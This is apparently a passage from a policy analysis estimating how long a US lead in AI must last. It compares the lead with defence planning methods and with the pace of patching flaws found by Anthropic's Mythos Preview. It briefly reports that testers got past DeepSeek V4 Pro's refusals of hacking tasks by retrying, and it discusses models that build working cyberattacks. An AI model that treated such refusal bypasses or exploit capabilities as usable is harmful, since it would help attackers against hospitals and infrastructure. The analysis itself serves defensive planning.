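Civilian advances reach China's military through conferences, research funds, state laboratories and industrial parks, under a policy called military-civil fusion. The Pentagon describes these channels but does not estimate how long a model takes to reach the military through them.

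The previous year's edition came closer to naming a threshold, because it identified an obstacle and how AI could remove it. According to DefenseScoop, Chinese military researchers had complained that the army lacked people with the language skills and cultural knowledge to write convincing propaganda for foreigners, and the Pentagon thought generative AI might make up for this. Someone could turn this into a test, for instance by checking whether Taiwanese readers can tell a Chinese model's posts from their neighbours', and record when each model passes.

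A yearly report may be too slow to keep up with AI. The Pentagon's report covering 2024 came out at the end of 2025, eleven months after DeepSeek had matched o1-preview.

The report has more detail about chips. It estimates that DeepSeek and its parent company have about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, and it describes how Huawei used shell companies to buy about two million processor dies from TSMC. It also quotes Huawei's founder's goal for Chinese companies to be able to supply 70 percent of the chip production chain by 2028. These figures help estimate how long a lead will last, but not how long it needs to last.

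### What the assessments contain

The table sets the three assessments beside ODNI's treatment of quantum computers and missiles. For the Pentagon's report, it covers the passages on AI.

| Assessment | Capability threshold | Date or probability for the adversary | Expected harm | Defender's response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI on AI | None | China aims to lead by 2030 | Weaker American competitiveness and security advantages | None |
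| NSA and its partners on AI | None | "Months", for frontier models in general | Faster, larger and more sophisticated cyberattacks | None, but urges faster updates |
| Department of War on AI | None | None | Better cyber operations, military decisions and propaganda | None |
| ODNI on quantum computers | A machine that breaks current encryption | Unclear | Exposure of financial, medical and government data | None |
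| ODNI on missiles | Able to strike the United States | More than 16,000 missiles by 2035 | Nuclear or conventional strikes | None |

Of the five entries that a justified target needs, the AI rows contain only the harmful event, described broadly. They neither support nor rule out Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months, and the same is true of a target of three months or five years.

The last column would also be empty for threats other than AI. The nearest thing to a response time in ODNI's assessment is a remark that both armies in the Ukraine war devise new weapons and countermeasures within weeks. Analysts could observe that on the battlefield, but nobody has yet watched a country's hospitals and power companies respond to a new AI model from start to finish.

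A planner might still try to derive a required lead from parts of these assessments. ODNI judges that if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, Chinese cyberattacks would probably cause "significant but recoverable" disruption to American transport. The planner could then define the harmful event as disruption from which ports and railways do not recover for months. The Pentagon dates China's readiness to fight that war to the end of 2027, but the planner would have to assume everything else needed to calculate the lead.

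Suppose an American company has a model capable of planning such an attack at the end of June 2026, and China has an equal one seven months later, in January 2027. If the attack would come only as part of the war, China still has to wait for its forces, so transport operators have 18 months to prepare. If the American model arrives a year later, at the end of June 2027, China matches it in January 2028, when its forces are ready, and the operators have only seven months. Operators have until both the model and the forces are ready, so the same lead can be long enough in 2026 and too short in 2027. The wait for forces adds time only against attacks that depend on a war. Criminals wouldn't wait for one, and the Pentagon says Chinese hackers have already broken into American infrastructure.

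### Secrecy, the limits of the assessors' job, or work not done

The missing links may exist in classified documents. ODNI offers policymakers "additional information in a classified setting", and the CIA's forecast of the Soviet bomb was also secret. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, points out in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that China has models that are not public. An agency that had learned what those models can do would have good reason to keep its AI forecast secret, to protect its source.

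But public assessments usually include some dates despite secrecy. The missile forecast for 2035 is one example. Another is the Defense Intelligence Agency's judgement, reported in the Vietnamese newspaper article *Mỹ cảnh báo Trung Quốc mở rộng năng lực tác chiến* (An ninh Thủ đô), that by the late 2020s China could deploy weapons in space that disable satellites with lasers or other beams. That judgement includes a capability, a harm and a rough date. Sullivan had access to the classified assessments until January 2025 and still called for a clear definition of success afterwards, which would be odd if a secret document had provided one. This is evidence against a secret derivation, but it doesn't rule out secret dates for particular Chinese capabilities, or work done since.

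Another possibility is that assessors are keeping to their job of describing threats and leaving policy to others. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, told a House committee that the briefing contained the agencies' assessments, not her own opinions. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also summarises evidence without recommending particular policies.

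This would account for two of the five missing entries, namely what the leader should do and how long that takes. The other three (the harmful event, the threshold and the adversary's date) describe a threat, so an analyst could supply them without discussing policy. Some official bodies also don't separate assessment from advice. The Five Eyes agencies gave plenty of advice, and Congress has charged the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission with both assessing the rivalry and recommending laws. The commission's latest report, *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), again attaches a date to a military milestone. According to Gertz, in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*, the commission found that China was making steady progress towards readiness to invade Taiwan in 2027.

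A description of a threat can influence policy even without numbers. In *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, Kozlowskyj (2026) expects ODNI's assessment to pressure the government to reconsider its cuts to research budgets.

The simplest explanation is that the information is spread across different organisations and nobody has combined it. CAISI and Britain's AISI test what models can do and measure how far behind the followers are. The intelligence agencies judge what China intends, the cyber agencies advise defenders, and the hospitals know how long an update takes. AISI has come closest to combining two kinds of information, by treating the lag of open models as preparation time, but it would also need an estimate of how long the preparation takes.

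By far the most convincing explanation for the missing response time is that officials never worked it out. How long American hospitals take to install updates is not an intelligence secret, and estimating it requires no judgement about a foreign government. If officials had estimated it and compared it with the lead, they would have had an obvious reason to publish the result, because the Five Eyes agencies were trying to persuade companies to hurry. It remains quite possible that officials have estimated the adversary's dates and kept them secret.

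### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress can order the missing work. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) included a section on research into AI and inadvertent escalation, meaning a conflict that grows although neither side wants it to, in its intelligence bill of May 2026. Congress had already gone further with the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which created an AI Futures Steering Committee in the Pentagon. The steering committee must forecast the development of advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, and assess the progress of America's adversaries. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

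The committee could be useful because it considers future AI and foreign progress together and is part of a department that knows how long its own programmes take. Its usefulness will depend largely on which capabilities it gives dates for. If it only estimates when China will have artificial general intelligence, hospitals will learn little, since a far less capable model could be enough to attack them. A range of dates for a model that can find and chain software flaws without an expert's help would let hospitals check whether nine months is fast enough.

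## How defence planning derives requirements from threats

Defence ministries routinely turn judgements about enemies into numbers because they have to decide how many divisions to fund and how far away a radar must detect an aircraft. The American military's procedures for doing this require thresholds and dates, which its public assessments of AI leave out. The closest precedent for a required lead in AI is the decades-long American effort to keep a technological lead over the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

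### Planning against one enemy or against many

Threat-based planning starts from a named enemy and a scenario. In the Bottom-Up Review of 1993, the Pentagon imagined Iraq invading its neighbours and North Korea invading South Korea at nearly the same time. It assumed each attacker might have 2,000 to 4,000 tanks and 500 to 1,000 combat aircraft, and estimated that defeating one of them would take four or five Army divisions and ten wings of Air Force fighters. Two wars would therefore take up to ten divisions and 20 wings, and the review recommended ten active divisions and 20 wings. Anyone who thought this force too large or too small could point to the assumption they disputed.

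The method fails when the enemy is not the one planners expected, or fights in a way the scenario left out. In its Quadrennial Defense Review, published weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon switched to capability-based planning. Planners using this approach start from how an adversary might fight, whoever it is, and look for forces that can cope with a range of threats.

Capability-based planning has the opposite weakness, in that it puts no limit on the requirement. Suppose the hospitals must prepare for the Chinese government after seven months, criminals after eleven, and a spy who might steal the American model on the first day. A planner who considers only the Chinese government has to find two more months, but covering every attacker would mean finishing the repairs before the model exists, which no lead can achieve. To get a usable number, the planner has to judge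 which attackers are too unlikely to plan for, and that requires assessing particular threats again. Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" is open-ended in the same way.

### The missile gap

A precise scenario can also be badly wrong. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile. A year later American intelligence agencies judged that it had the technical and industrial capacity to field 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. In September 1961, after studying photographs from the first spy satellites, they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the true number was probably four.

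By then the estimates had affected American requirements. In November 1957 the Gaither committee, which advised President Eisenhower, urged him to raise the planned first force of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600. Eisenhower resisted. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap, and in March 1961 he asked Congress for more missile submarines and twice the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning. The forecasts made a large force look like the minimum, but they were not the only cause, since the Air Force had wanted far more than 1,000 missiles.

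The agencies had estimated what Soviet factories could build, and many Americans mistook this for a forecast of what Soviet leaders would build. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting of mass production, although he was waiting for a more practical missile. The correction in September 1961 came too late to have much effect on the build-up.

The CIA had made the opposite error in forecasting the Soviet bomb, putting the most probable date too late. Either kind of error directly distorts the estimate of the required lead. If China needs nine months to match a new model but officials believe it needs four, the hospitals' repair programme will seem to require five more months of lead, although it requires none.

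### Critical intelligence parameters

Weapon programmes now have a procedure for catching outdated estimates of a threat. It uses critical intelligence parameters, which are levels of enemy performance at which a weapon no longer does its job. Suppose a new bomber must fly undetected between enemy radars that stand 100 kilometres apart. If each radar can detect the bomber at 40 kilometres, the bomber has a safe corridor 20 kilometres wide. The corridor closes if the detection range reaches 50 kilometres, so that range is a critical intelligence parameter for the bomber.

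The procedure starts with a threat report for the programme, the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report. According to AcqNotes' *Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT)*, an unofficial guide to the rules, part of the Department of Defense writes the report and, for the largest programmes, the Defense Intelligence Agency checks it. The next steps are set by the department's *DOD Instruction 5000.86 Acquisition Intelligence* (2020), which requires planners to consider the threat expected at least ten years after the weapon enters service. The armed services compare the date when the enemy is expected to reach each critical value with the programme's own timetable, and try to fund an upgrade before then. If the enemy gets there first, the programme manager must convene a Configuration Steering Board to decide what to change. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also reviews such breaches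 and recommends responses.

If intelligence analysts expect the enemy's radars to reach 50 kilometres in 2034, and a better coating for the bomber takes six years to develop and install, work has to start by 2028. This is the condition L ≥ R, with L counted from the day the work could start.

The formal definition of a critical parameter is in a Defense Intelligence Agency directive on a classified network, and the values are presumably secret too, so outsiders can't judge how well the procedure works. Congress's audit office, the GAO, has identified at least one weakness. Its report *Defense Intelligence* (2016) found that the Defense Department had no certification for some of the staff who supply intelligence to weapon programmes.

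The department has since abolished another part of the system, a joint process called JCIDS that had approved the requirements for new weapons for 22 years. The Department of Defense's August 2025 memo, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, ordered officials to withdraw the JCIDS manuals within 120 days and let each service determine its own requirements. The council that used to approve requirements now ranks "Key Operational Problems" every year, and a new Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board is meant to connect those problems to budgets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* describes the aim as faster development of new weapons.

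The memo changed who sets requirements, but it did not obviously end the comparison of threat dates with programme dates. That comparison rests on the 2020 instruction, which will need revising because it refers to the JCIDS manual in several places. Under the new system, someone could propose defence against AI-driven cyberattacks as a Key Operational Problem. A place in the ranking would bring attention and perhaps money, but would not show how much time the defence needs.

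### A critical parameter for AI

The same procedure can be sketched for the hospitals. The AI column below uses "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated network attack. Both columns are illustrative.

| Step | Bomber | Hospital networks |
|---|---|---|
| What the defence relies on | A gap between enemy radars | Few attackers can take over a whole network |
| Critical value | Radar detects the bomber at 50 km | A model completes "The Last Ones" in at least half its attempts |
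| How analysts follow the enemy's progress | Intelligence on radar trials | Tests of each new Chinese model |
| Expected date | 2034 | November 2026 to September 2027 |
| Response and its length | New coating, six years | Repairs, nine months |

The dates for the hospitals are July 2026, when the two best American models were already above the critical value, plus 4 to 14 months, Epoch AI's range of past lags. If repairs also began at the start of July, they would end at the start of April 2027, five months after the earliest date and five months before the latest.

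A lower value could give warning. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts in July, so a rule requiring a review when a Chinese model first succeeded would have triggered one that month. Officials could then have decided whether to speed up the repairs while K3 was still far from the critical value.

The test would need improving before anyone relied on it. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent has about a 15 percent chance of triggering a false alarm by succeeding in at least five of ten attempts. With 40 attempts and the same 50 percent pass mark, the chance falls below 1 percent. Testers could also make up for the lack of defenders in "The Last Ones" by using a copy of a real hospital network with its alarms switched on.

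### Lead time over the Soviet Union

Critical parameters protect one weapon at a time. To protect their wider technological lead, Western governments relied on export controls, which they coordinated from about 1950 through a committee called CoCom. In 1976 a Defense Science Board task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, reported on these controls in *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*. The task force advised officials to assess the lead by comparing the American position with what the buyer's factories could already do and how fast the buyer was advancing.

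The task force distinguished three rates of advance. The slowest was for a country with little industry or research of its own, the middle one for a capable country working without imported technology, and the fastest for a capable country with foreign teachers. It gave no figures, but suppose a country is 30 points behind the United States on some measure of jet engine manufacturing. If it gains six points a year on its own, it will reach today's American level in five years. If an American company builds it a factory and trains the staff, it might gain 15 points a year and get there in two, which would shorten the American lead by three years.

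Bucy's task force wanted officials to weigh the immediate gain from a sale against what the buyer would soon achieve anyway. They could approve sales that gave the buyer small improvements it was about to make itself, but should refuse any that gave it a breakthrough. The task force called lead time "extremely perishable", because the leader has to discover each improvement without help, while the follower also learns from ideas that spread. Gan's model of AI uses the same mechanism. The task force's goal was a "meaningful" lead time, but in discussing that goal it didn't specify a number of years.

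A National Academies panel estimated in *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a chapter of *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), that the Soviet Union was 5 to 10 years behind in most technology with both civilian and military uses, and was not catching up. Yet many of the weapons Soviet forces had in the field were as modern as Western ones. The Soviet military had priority access to scientists and equipment, while Western weapons often contained older technology than civilian products did. The Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* claimed that the Soviet military needed half as long as the American one to turn a new technology into a weapon. If, for illustration, those times were 6 and 12 years, a 6-year technological lead would have produced no lead in weapons.

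According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, nobody knew how much the controls had delayed Soviet weapons. Documents that a KGB officer code-named Farewell gave to the West showed that about 70 percent of the Western items the Soviet Union obtained were under export control. The share was the same in 1981–85 as in 1976–80, when controls were looser. The documents also showed that the Soviet Union met only about a third of its requirements each year, so it must have waited for some of what it wanted. Export controls could do little about espionage, which was the Soviet military's most valuable channel for obtaining Western items.

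The Pentagon had tried to express the benefits in money instead. A study it commissioned in 1985 looked at 79 rejected export applications and estimated that approving them would have saved the Soviet Union between $500 million and $1 billion a year. The panel was unconvinced, because the study assumed that a rejected buyer never got the technology elsewhere and that Soviet industry could have made full use of it. The study also gave a figure of $20 to 50 billion a year for the wider Soviet effort to acquire technology, which the panel found had no support in the text. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* still used that figure in June 1987 as the cost to Western defence budgets. The panel estimated that the controls cost the United States at least $9 billion a year, according to *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls*. Comparing this with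 the Pentagon's lower figure would understate the benefits of the controls, because the $9 billion covers the whole system and the Pentagon's estimate covers only 79 applications.

The National Academies' *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* calls the technological lead vital to Western security, but the panel had no criterion for which technologies the lead had to cover. It explained that one official might block only parts for weapons, another might add factory machinery, and a third might add subsidised grain because cheap food frees Soviet money for arms. The panel thought Bucy's criteria were sound in theory but not always useful in practice, and it tried to write better ones but gave up. It recommended limiting controls to technologies with easily identified military uses, largely because allies would cooperate with that.

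### What carries over to AI

The panel asked which technologies might help an enemy, and almost any technology might. Critical parameters can narrow the question, because a programme manager asks only what would defeat one particular bomber. AI planners can do the same by starting from the hospitals' defences and working out what a model would have to do to break them. The U.S. Space Force already asks sponsors of new requirements to identify emerging technologies that would seriously undermine those requirements.

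General-purpose models make this more work because improving a model can make it more dangerous in many fields at once, at different rates. V4 Pro's test scores were similarly uneven. Planners would therefore need separate parameters for areas such as hospitals, power grids and DNA order screening, and the required lead would differ for each. A single figure for the country would have to be the longest of these leads, or the longest that officials think worth paying for.

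The rule of looking ten years past a weapon's entry into service doesn't carry over to AI, because nobody can usefully describe the models of 2036. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) raises a related doubt about whether the Pentagon's ways of buying software can keep up with changing models and data. Analysts should repeat the comparison whenever a strong new model appears. Cold War procedures were much slower. When a controlled product became available from countries outside CoCom, American law gave the government up to 18 months to get that supply stopped before it had to lift the control. Eighteen months is more than twice the average American lead in AI since 2023.

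Bucy's advice on what to protect fits AI less well than his way of measuring a lead. His task force thought selling a product was fairly safe, because taking it apart rarely revealed how to make it. Selling access to an AI model, however, exposes it to distillation. The task force also expected breakthroughs to be easier to protect than small improvements, since few people understand them at first. But DeepSeek matched OpenAI's breakthrough in reasoning, o1-preview, in less time than the average lag. Planners therefore shouldn't count on extra time after a breakthrough, though one case doesn't disprove the rule and GPT-4 stayed ahead for much longer.

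The missile gap suggests treating estimates of capacity with care. An estimate of how many chips China has shows what models it could train, just as the 1958 forecast showed how many missiles Soviet factories could build. Satellites eventually showed how many missiles the Soviet Union actually had. Tests of published Chinese models similarly show some of what China has trained, but they miss unpublished models.

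The meeting that follows a breach may be the hardest part to transfer. A bomber programme has a manager with a budget, a timetable and a duty to call the board together. Nobody has that role across thousands of hospitals, each with its own managers and software suppliers. If a Chinese model reached the critical value next month, testers could announce it the same day, but no one would have the authority to make all the hospitals finish their repairs sooner.

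## The lead needed to repair defences before adversaries catch up

Of the reasons for wanting a lead, repairing software is the easiest to quantify, because people can count the flaws they find, the fixes they write and the computers that install them. In 2026 Anthropic ran something close to a trial when it gave selected defenders a model that it withheld from everyone else. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the results for open-source software. By 2 November the company had reported 5,087 flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain this software, and they had fixed 629, or about 12 percent.

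### Adaptation buffers

For software, Toner's "adaptation buffer" runs from the first of these steps to the last:

1. A frontier model becomes able to find and exploit serious flaws.
2. Its developer gives trusted defenders early access.
3. The defenders find flaws, check that they are real and report them to the software's maintainers.
4. The maintainers write and release fixes.
5. Hospitals, banks and other users install the fixes.
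6. An adversary gets a comparable model.

The lead is long enough if step 5 is complete before step 6.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that society should adapt to dangerous capabilities as well as restrict them. Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can raise L by delaying the spread of a capability, for instance by keeping new models private for some months. Forecasting dangerous skills earlier lowers R. But the buffer could end without any new model if someone discovers a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

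The 4 to 7 months of preparation time that AISI measured applies to defenders with access to the best closed models. Defenders without access have to wait for other people's fixes. The safeguards in open models hardly extend this time. DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) lists eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access to the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of it and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

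These were mostly software makers, a sensible place to start because one fix by Microsoft can protect millions of customers. Operators of essential services came later. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the 150 or so organisations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and health care. In October Anthropic merged the project into a wider programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

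Anthropic wrote in its April announcement that defending the world's computer systems "might take years", while AI would advance substantially within months. In June it expected many other companies to have similar models in 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. That estimate was too long for one important skill, since GLM-5.3 could build working attacks by late September. By Anthropic's estimates, the response time R is therefore longer than the lead L, so it is more useful to ask how much of the repair can be done before others catch up.

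### What the defenders fixed

The best results come from Mozilla, whose Firefox 150 release fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 in Firefox 148. VPN Central's *Mozilla Fixed 423 Firefox Security Bugs in April* divides the month's 423 fixes into those 271, 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 from Mozilla's other work, some of which also used Mythos Preview.

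Many of the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities found by Claude Mythos may have been minor, but the credits in Mozilla's official notice are weak evidence for this. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* infers it because the notice credits Claude with only three of more than 40 listed vulnerabilities. VPN Central reports that those three came from earlier work and weren't among the 271.

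In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, calls the defects "finite" and says defenders can at last find them all. The defects are finite in any one version of the code, but the number found rose from 22 to 271 when a better model searched, so a still better model might find hundreds more. Holley's claim will be easier to believe once a much stronger model has searched Firefox and found few new defects.

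Mozilla also had unusual advantages. It owns the code, employs security engineers and can send updates straight to its users' browsers. Large companies that control their own code have been quick as well. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning service used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to the company's progress report of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported many more fixes in Anthropic's own systems.

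### What remained unpatched

Repairs to open-source software stall well before anyone writes a fix. By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. The six security firms that check them for Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94 percent of those. Anthropic has not yet told maintainers about many of the confirmed flaws, partly because it has too few people to write the reports.

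The slow checking helps spare maintainers from worthless reports. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that anyone can cheaply prompt a model to find a "problem" in some code, but the maintainers need time and money to deal with the report. Until a few months earlier, most such reports had been worthless. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic now also runs a scanner that sends findings without a human check. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the scanner and confirmed six as minor, with nine still to assess.

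The curl figures come from the harshest review of the project, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck. The review counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings and calls the result a staggering failure. That comparison is unfair to the maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The 217 is also probably too low. It comes from Anthropic's detailed ledger, but Anthropic's overall count is 629, and VulnCheck has found 442 published vulnerability records that credit Anthropic.

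Ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses "duplicate" for a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise reflects repeated entries more than rediscovery by others. VulnCheck also cites the rise, but takes it as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. If he is right, there was never much of a lead in finding flaws. Anthropic partly concedes this, writing that public models can already find large numbers of them. There is stronger evidence of a lead in carrying out attacks, because Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated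 network attacks.

Figures from the partners are larger but harder to interpret. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. More than 33,000 flaws were serious, counting both the partners' findings and Anthropic's own in open-source software. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 patches by early October, but only 33 organisations supplied data. If each patch fixed one flaw, that would be about 7 percent of the 129,000. But one patch can fix many flaws, so the true share could be far higher.

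### How fast maintainers fix flaws

In May, Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. At that point, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. That average can include only patched flaws, and it will rise as maintainers patch the slower ones. Using it to estimate how long repairs take is the same mistake as estimating how long leads last from only the capabilities that followers have already matched.

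A better estimate follows one batch of reports over time. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, preserved the count for 22 May. By then, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and maintainers had fixed 97, leaving 1,499. Over the next 5.4 months, maintainers fixed 532 more. Some of those fixes must have been for flaws reported later, but even if all of them were for the original 1,499, maintainers would have fixed 35 percent of that batch. At that pace, the number of unfixed flaws would halve every 8.5 months.

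The real pace could be faster. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some of the 1,499 reports were duplicates or false alarms. If a third of the reports were duplicates or false alarms, the number of real flaws would have halved in about five months. Maintainers also seem to fix serious flaws first. By May they had fixed 14 percent of the serious flaws and 6 percent of all reported flaws.

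None of these figures covers installation. Anthropic warns that users may not have widely installed the fixes it counts, and it does not track whether they have. Installing a fix is the last step for a hospital and may take the longest.

### The repair calculation

The hospitals' nine-month programme had an exact end, when the last hospital installed the last fix. Real repairs usually go quickly at first and then drag on. A simple way to describe this is to assume that hospitals fix a constant fraction of the remaining exposed systems in each period. If half of what remains is fixed every h months, the share still exposed after t months is

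2^(−t/h)

Suppose the fixes are available on the first day and the hospitals fix half of their remaining systems every 2 months (h = 2). The 2-month figure is an assumption, since Glasswing provides no installation data. The hospitals would then have fixed 75 percent of their systems after 4 months, 91 percent after 7, 95 percent after 8.6 and 99 percent after 13.3.

The required lead therefore depends on how much exposure the government will tolerate. Call the tolerated share e. Some systems may also be impossible to fix, such as a scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business. If u is the share that will never be fixed, the required lead is

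t = h × log₂((1 − u) / (e − u))

as long as e is larger than u. If it isn't, no lead is long enough. The table gives the result in months for three cases. The last one uses the pace of the open-source maintainers.

| Share of systems the government will leave exposed | Half fixed every 2 months | Half fixed every 2 months, 3% never fixed | Half fixed every 8.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.0 | 4.3 | 17.0 |
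| 10% | 6.6 | 7.6 | 28.2 |
| 5% | 8.6 | 11.2 | 36.7 |
| 1% | 13.3 | Never | 56.5 |

The 3 percent of systems that can't be fixed hardly matter to a government that accepts 25 percent exposure, but they add two and a half months to the lead needed by one that accepts 5 percent. Repairs alone can't reduce exposure to 1 percent, so a government that insists on that level would have to replace those scanners or disconnect them from the network. Buying new ones could take longer than all the software repairs.

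If the government takes three months to notice the danger and organise a response, as in the original hospital case, each figure in the table rises by three months. With a seven-month lead, the hospitals would have four months for repairs and would reach 75 percent instead of 91 percent.

On the first column's assumptions, the six to seven months that America probably has is enough to fix about 90 percent of systems. A 12-month lead, the bottom of Anthropic's range, would be enough to fix 98 percent. At the maintainers' pace, a 12-month lead would be enough for 62 percent and a 24-month lead for 86 percent. Even these figures are too optimistic for hospitals, which can't install a fix until maintainers release it. If maintainers halve the unfixed flaws every 8.5 months and hospitals then install each fix at the two-month rate, hospitals would have closed only 29 percent of the flaws after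 seven months.

For a government that accepts 5 percent exposure, the required lead could be as short as nine months or longer than three years. Narrowing that range would require finding out how quickly American maintainers write fixes and American hospitals install them. Better intelligence about China would not narrow it.

### When one open flaw is enough

An attacker needs only one flaw that works. Suppose each hospital has 20 flaws, any of which would let an attacker in, and fixes each independently at the two-month rate. After seven months, the average hospital has fixed 91 percent of its flaws, but only 16 percent of hospitals have fixed all 20. It would take 17 months for 95 percent of hospitals to fix all 20. Hospitals often install many fixes at once, so the share fully protected after seven months would be higher than 16 percent.

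Many attacks depend on a chain of flaws, though, and fixing any one of them breaks the chain. If an attack needs three particular flaws and each remains open in 9 percent of hospitals after seven months, all three are open in fewer than one hospital in a thousand. An attacker with a good model would look for other chains, but fewer remain as repairs continue. Precautions such as requiring a second proof of identity at login also limit the damage, even before any particular flaw is fixed. Planners should therefore define exposure as the share of hospitals an attacker could actually shut down, since the share of flaws still open might be much higher or lower.

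Attackers have made little use of these flaws so far. VulnCheck knows of only two among its 442 that anyone has exploited. But for most of that time attackers had no model comparable to Mythos Preview, so the figure doesn't show what they would do with one.

### Faster repairs and faster attacks

The calculation assumes that repairs proceed at a fixed speed, but AI can write fixes in addition to finding flaws, and many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview for this. Even a small speedup could remove the need for the extra 1.6 months of lead. If hospitals halved their remaining exposure every 1.6 months instead of every 2, they would reach 95 percent within seven months.

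But AI helps least with the steps that now take the longest. People still check the reports, maintainers decide whether a fix might break something, and a hospital has to take its scanners out of service to patch them. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund that Anthropic set up in August to help open-source developers fix flaws. The fund provides Claude credits, which will help a volunteer write a fix but won't pay for the volunteer's time.

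AI also speeds up attacks. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, which is how GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox. Attackers may also find the same flaws independently. Anthropic says it sees this more often as models improve, and from 1 January 2027 it will give maintainers less time before it publishes the flaws it has found. The limit for serious flaws will fall from 90 days to 30, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Once a fix is out, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before releasing full technical details.

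This creates a deadline that doesn't depend on the lead, because an attacker who can read the full details of a flaw doesn't need a model good enough to find it. At the two-month rate, 60 percent of hospitals would still be exposed 45 days after a fix comes out, and 71 percent after 30 days. The arguments for the shorter limit are that secrecy protects nobody if attackers will soon find the flaw anyway, and that a deadline makes maintainers work faster. The second argument is doubtful, since Anthropic already holds reports of serious flaws that have passed the old 90-day limit without a fix. For critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, Anthropic will agree on a timetable with the maker. Hospitals need that exception, with a timetable that includes time to install the fix.

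### Biological threats

A hospital can fix a software flaw before anyone exploits it, but much of the defence against a new disease can't begin until people fall ill. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine that December. A longer lead in AI would not have shortened those eleven months. It could only have given governments more time to prepare before the outbreak.

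Toner's list of such preparations includes DNA screening, stockpiles of protective equipment, outbreak monitoring, factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine, and a universal flu vaccine. These take very different amounts of time to put in place. A government can buy masks within months, but nobody knows when there will be a universal flu vaccine. Toner, who disclaims expertise in biosecurity, gives no durations, so h still can't be estimated from this list. DNA screening is also vulnerable to a single open flaw, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

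The starting date is easier to determine. In 2025 Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's warning that its Deep Research system could almost do this. The longest lag Epoch AI has recorded since 2023 was 14 months, and more time than that will have passed by the end of 2026. Unless other developers are much further behind in biology than in AI generally, defenders can no longer count on a lead for that threat.

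## The lead needed for a military advantage

An army that wants to stay stronger than a rival needs better systems in the field for as long as the rivalry lasts, whereas a hospital can finish its repairs. Benchmarks measure only who has the better model, and soldiers may wait years before they can use it.

### Effective lead

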